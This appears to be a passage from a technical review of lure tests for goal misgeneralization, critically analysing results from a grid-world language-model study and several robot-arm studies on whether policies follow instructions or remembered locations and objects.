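The top row is not yet proof of search, because the agent may have stored the detour or used a method that works only when there is one route. The developer should add a second way around, close the one the agent prefers, and check whether the agent takes the other. If the channels that hold the route are known, the developer can also check them for signs that the agent replaces a rejected path before it moves.

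A failed swap is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes swapping activity in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, between grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Swapping activity in one layer never changed the model's chosen action in 456 attempts, while swapping it in all layers always did. The information was apparently spread across layers, so replacing it in one was not enough. But swapping every layer can be close to showing the model a different grid, in which case the result is little help in identifying which part of the network matters.

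As of December 2026, no paper appears to report the whole procedure with a visible lure, though someone may have described such a test online. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied would be a good place to start because much of its route-finding is already known. It receives an image with one pixel per square, where red pixels mark targets, and it builds paths backward from the targets. A developer could add an orange pixel that brings no reward and check whether the network starts to build a path from it. If it does, the developer could block that path with a wall and see whether the network replaces it with another path to the same pixel.

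## Running lure tests on language-model and robot agents

The maze agents learned a single goal from reward. A language-model agent or a robot usually gets its goal as a written instruction, which the developer can change from one episode to the next. Suppose a developer tells a robot arm to pick up the yellow star. In the demonstrations that trained the arm, the star always stood at the back left of the table. But at the table where the developer runs the test, the demonstrations always picked up a red cube. Several lures could now draw the arm away from the star:

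| Lure | What it matches | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow circle | Part of the instruction | Replace it with a blue circle |
| The red cube | The scene, because demonstrations at this table always picked it up | Remove it, or replace it with an unfamiliar object |
| The back left of the table | The training data for this instruction | Request an object that used to stand elsewhere |
| A key | Wider training data, such as text about games in which keys open doors | Replace it with an object that has no such associations |

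In the formula for an object's value, the features now depend on the instruction i as well as the object x, so V(x, i) = w·φ(x, i). One feature might be 1 if x has the color named in the instruction, and another might be 1 if x is the object picked up in demonstrations at this table. If the developer asks for a red star instead, the color feature changes and the table feature doesn't, so the developer can tell some explanations of the agent's choice apart by changing only the instruction.

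### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a lure test on GPT-OSS-20B. The model read a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time, and its prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. Another grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them.

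| Measurement | Result | What chance alone would give |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that collected the key, no door | 17% | Near 0% if the key is far from every shortest path, more if it is on or beside one |
| Non-optimal moves that led toward the key, no door | 75% | 50% in some positions, 100% in others |
| Runs that collected the key, two equal paths | 67.3% | 50% if the model has no other reason to prefer a path |

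The first figure comes from about 100 runs, so given sampling error, the true rate could be between about 11% and 26%. Some of that rate may reflect incidental contact, but the researchers describe a matched control without the key only for the two-path grid.

The model's accuracy suggests, though, that the key was no more than a few steps from a shortest path. On average, 2.8% of the model's moves in the grid without a door were non-optimal. Even if all of these came from the 17% of runs that collected the key, they would make up only about 16% of the moves in those runs, or two moves in a run of 12. A model that occasionally takes a wrong step could therefore have picked up the key by accident a few times.

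The chance level for the 75% depends on the layout. If the goal is up and to the right in open space, the non-optimal moves are down and left. Both bring the agent closer to a key that is down and to the left, but only the downward move brings it closer to a key that is down and to the right. Detours to the key also raise the figure, because the steps toward the key count as non-optimal and the steps back toward the goal count as optimal. The 75% is therefore partly the same evidence as the 17%. The 75% is also based on few moves. If a run takes 12 moves, 100 runs contain only about 34 non-optimal ones.

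For the two-path grid, the interval is about 58% to 76%, which excludes 50%. But the model might prefer one path for another reason, such as a habit of moving right before moving up. The researchers found that reflecting or rotating ordinary grids did not significantly change the model's accuracy, but this doesn't rule out such a habit, because a move along either shortest path counts as accurate. It would be more useful to know how often the model took the key's path when the key was absent, but the researchers instead report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Some of that difference would occur even between two runs without a key, because the model chooses its moves partly at random.

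They also say that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but a difference of about four runs in 100 could easily be chance. The detours in the grid without a door break the instruction, but taking the key's path doesn't, since both paths are equally short.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. However, the prompt included an explanation that keys open doors, even when the grid had no door, and a note at every step on whether the model was carrying a key. Either the prompt or the training data could therefore have drawn the model to the key. A developer could delete the explanation, or keep it and give the object a made-up name. If the renamed object attracts the model as much as the key did, the prompt is enough to explain the attraction.

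### Color and shape on a real table

*WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026) tested color and shape lures on a real robot arm. The arm used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers had trained it further on 480 demonstrations of picking up one of eight colored blocks and placing it on a mat. If an instruction asks for the green cube, for example, only the word "green" identifies it among cubes of other colors, and only the word "cube" identifies it among green objects of other shapes.

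The researchers ran 432 trials with one, two, four or six lures. With six lures of the target's shape, the arm succeeded in 77.78% of trials when the target was near its usual position and 72.22% when it could be anywhere on the table. With six lures of the target's color, it succeeded in only 20.83% and 16.67% of trials in the same two conditions. An arm that ignored shape and grasped one of the seven same-colored objects at random would pick the right one about 14% of the time.

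These figures cover the whole task of picking up and placing the target and don't show which object the arm grasped when it failed. Still, the same-shape trials are a good control for clutter because they put as many objects on the table. The arm also succeeded in 66.67% of trials with 11 objects of mixed colors and shapes. The 432 trials average only 27 for each combination of conditions, but sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

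Confusion over color may not be the whole explanation. With one same-color lure, the arm succeeded in 85.71% of trials, or six successes for every failure. If every failure was a grasp of the lure, and each added lure was just as attractive, the arm should have succeeded in 6/(6 + 6), or 50%, of trials with six lures. It did much worse, so something else changed as lures were added. The 12 objects that Kabir and colleagues list include at most three others of any target's color, so they must have used additional objects or copies, which might have been unfamiliar or harder to avoid. The model may also have learned the word "green" better than "pillar" or "triangular block", in which case its weakness is partly one of vocabulary.

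Lower success alone is weak evidence that a lure attracts a robot. In simulation, Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, placed either a random object or a second copy of the target on the table:

| Other object on the table | Success after 250 demonstrations | Success after 2,500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.63% | 80.00% |
| Random object | 50.19% | 71.35% |
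| Second copy of the target | 49.23% | 74.13% |

The copy lowered success about as much as the random object did. This policy receives a mask marking the target in each image instead of a verbal instruction, and its visual features come only from the marked area. It could hardly have detected the copy, which probably lowered success by getting in the way or hiding part of the target. A developer who had tested only the copy might have concluded that the robot mistook it for the target.

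Robots also commonly touch other objects incidentally on a crowded table. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested policies in thousands of cluttered simulated scenes. π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, touched an object other than its target in 84% of the scenes. A lure test on a robot should therefore record both which object the gripper first closes on and whether the task succeeds.

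### Reaching for something that isn't there

A robot arm can also treat a place as its target. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered scenes in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for training and testing robot policies. In one task, the arm picks up a bottle of salad dressing and puts it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters.

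Removing the bottle is a useful test because the arm then can't be responding to an object in that place. But Zhou and colleagues describe individual examples and don't say how often the arm did this.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how well three models do on LIBERO's original tasks without any instruction:

| Model | Success with instruction | Success without instruction |
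|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% |

These are averages over four groups of tasks. In one group, all ten tasks share the same scene, and success without an instruction fell to 10.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 10.2% for π0.5 and 3.4% for π0. A policy that always performed the same task would score 10%. In the other groups, the scene reveals much more about the task.

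The researchers then requested different objects in familiar scenes. On average, the three models touched the requested object in 39.0% of episodes. When the researchers removed the object used in that scene during training, the figure rose to 64.4%. This is strong evidence that the familiar object was a lure, although removing any object also clears space for the arm. Removing an unrelated object of similar size would show how much the extra space matters.

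The place and the familiar object probably both attract the arm, to different degrees in different models and scenes. Removing the object helped, so the place can't be the only attraction. The arm also closed on empty space in the salad dressing task, which suggests that the object isn't the only one either.

### Separating the scene from the instruction

Fang and colleagues attribute these failures to vision, arguing that the scene triggers a familiar movement and the instruction is too weak to change it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this explanation holds for some models, but in others the instruction itself sends the arm to the wrong place.

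Researchers tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In the moved-object test, they swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. With five of the models, the gripper first closed where the requested object had been during training in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. With the sixth, π0.5, it closed at the training location in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested object in 42. That is more than the roughly 16 expected if the gripper had closed at random on one of the five remaining objects in the 79 episodes where it didn't close at the training location.

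This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction guides the robot arm, because both would lead it to the same place. The arm might go there because demonstrations in this scene always went there, or because the requested object was always there.

In the changed-instruction test, Zhang and colleagues left the scene alone and requested another object in it. They chose scenes where the requested object was not in its training place, and where that place was not the one that the scene's original task used. An arm that follows the scene, one that follows the instruction to a remembered place and one that finds the requested object would therefore go to three different places:

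| Model | Episodes | Place used in the scene's original task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly ignored the new instruction. The other three responded to it, but went to where the requested object used to be. A developer who ran only the moved-object test would have put π0 and OpenVLA-OFT in the same category.

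These results seem to conflict with those of Fang and colleagues, who found that π0 touched the scene's original object in 59.4% of episodes in a similar group of tasks. But the studies count different things, since an arm can touch several objects before it grasps one. In these LIBERO tasks, the requested object also always stood in one of two places during training. If the original object and the newly requested one stood in the same place during training, the arm would go to the same spot whether it followed the scene or the instruction, so some of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to the scene might come from the instruction.

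### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it could locate objects by name. These models process the image, the instruction and the movement as lists of tokens, and attention determines how strongly each token draws on the others. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average. So π0.5 appeared to find the object, yet its arm usually went to the old place.

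The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the instruction, and the movement tokens then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the movement tokens attend to the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues masked each route by setting the relevant attention to zero, without changing the image or the instruction.

They also used a stricter count of correct reaches. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood in a place that other training tasks had used, so the arm might have gone there out of habit. They stopped counting those reaches but kept the episodes in the total of 200, so the highest possible count was 120. The table shows where the gripper first closed in the moved-object test:

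| Routes left open | π0.5, moved object | π0.5, training place | π0, moved object | π0, training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 119 | 0 | 197 |
| Image route only | 64 | 61 | 0 | 198 |
| Direct route only | 0 | 112 | 0 | 126 |
| Neither | 4 | 86 | 2 | 128 |

In π0.5, masking the image route reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0, so the model uses that route to find the object. Masking the direct route raised correct reaches to 64 and increased successful tasks from 15 to 81 of 200, because the direct route had been pulling the arm back to the training place. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a repeat with 250 episodes, although 100 of those repeated the tasks, starting states and random seed of episodes in the first batch.

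The results for π0 are quite different. Its arm went to the training place in 197 or 198 episodes when the image route was open and in 126 or 128 when it was not. The direct route made almost no difference. In π0, the instruction therefore pulls the arm to the training place through the image route, which helps π0.5 find the object. This may be because the image route in π0 does not single out the object. When the researchers changed the object's name in the instruction, the image tokens changed more at the named objects than elsewhere in π0.5, but less in π0.

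With both routes masked, the instruction can't affect the movement, but π0 still went to the training place in 128 episodes, so the scene must also contribute. In OpenVLA-OFT, a reach to the training place can come from the scene. In π0, it can come from the scene and an instruction that doesn't locate the object, and in π0.5, from a remembered place that overrides a correct location.

To see what the movement tokens in π0.5 take directly from the instruction, Zhang and colleagues had them read a different instruction from the one the image tokens read. In a task that requested orange juice, the movement tokens read an instruction for a second object. The arm then went to where that object had been in training in 16 of 50 episodes, but never when the movement tokens read the original instruction or none at all. The words apparently can direct the arm to a learned location even when the object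 is no longer there.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route masked and in 213 of 250 with the image route masked. Either route is usually enough when both lead to the same place, just as running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in CoinRun's training levels.

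The researchers also used the masks to correct the model. Let v be the movement that π0.5 predicts at one step of its calculation, a the prediction with part of the image route masked, and b the prediction with the direct route masked. They replaced v with

v + 5(v − a) − (v − b).

The formula amplifies the first bracket, which is the contribution of the image route, and removes the second, which is the contribution of the direct route. Over ten tasks with moved objects, the share of episodes with a correct reach rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

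Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the failure is goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task. π0.5 improved with no further training, so it already had much of the ability. With the same correction, π0 made only 6 correct reaches in 500 episodes and had no successes. It may be unable to find a moved object by name, although a different correction or some training might help.

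The cause can vary between objects even within a single model. In π0.5, the name "BBQ sauce" drew little attention to the sauce in particular, and the arm did no better at reaching it when the image route was amplified or the direct route was removed. A developer should test several objects before deciding why a model returns to old places.

### Why these tests say little about search

The changed-instruction test and the masks give good evidence about what determines where the arm goes, but they hardly test how it gets there. In these scenes, the arm can usually move to an object almost directly, so path distance and straight-line distance are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 reached every object moved less than 20 centimeters, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 centimeters, and 24% of those moved farther. Either a searcher or a feature-follower could produce this decline,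 because both give less weight to distant objects.

How the model produces movements doesn't settle the question either. π0.5 predicts ten actions, carries out five, and then predicts ten more from new images. Robotics researchers call this replanning, but a model can predict a sequence of actions without comparing it with any other.

A developer could adapt the detour test by putting a low wall between the gripper and the yellow star, but would first have to check that the arm can avoid walls. Rasouli and colleagues tested three policies on every task in cluttered scenes, and the one that collided least still hit something in 68% of scenes.

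The researchers also trained a decoder to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next moves from its internal activity before it began to reason. The decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among four directions. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because moves in a grid tend to repeat. If each move were the same as the last one 60% of the time, guessing one direction for all five moves would be right in about 3% of cases.

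Even an accurate decoder would show only that the model represents some of its future moves, not that it compared them with alternatives. These grids also contained no key. A developer could run the decoder on grids with a useless key and check whether the predicted moves lead to the key before the model steps toward it. The developer could then add a wall that forces a detour to the key and check whether the predicted moves change to go around the wall.
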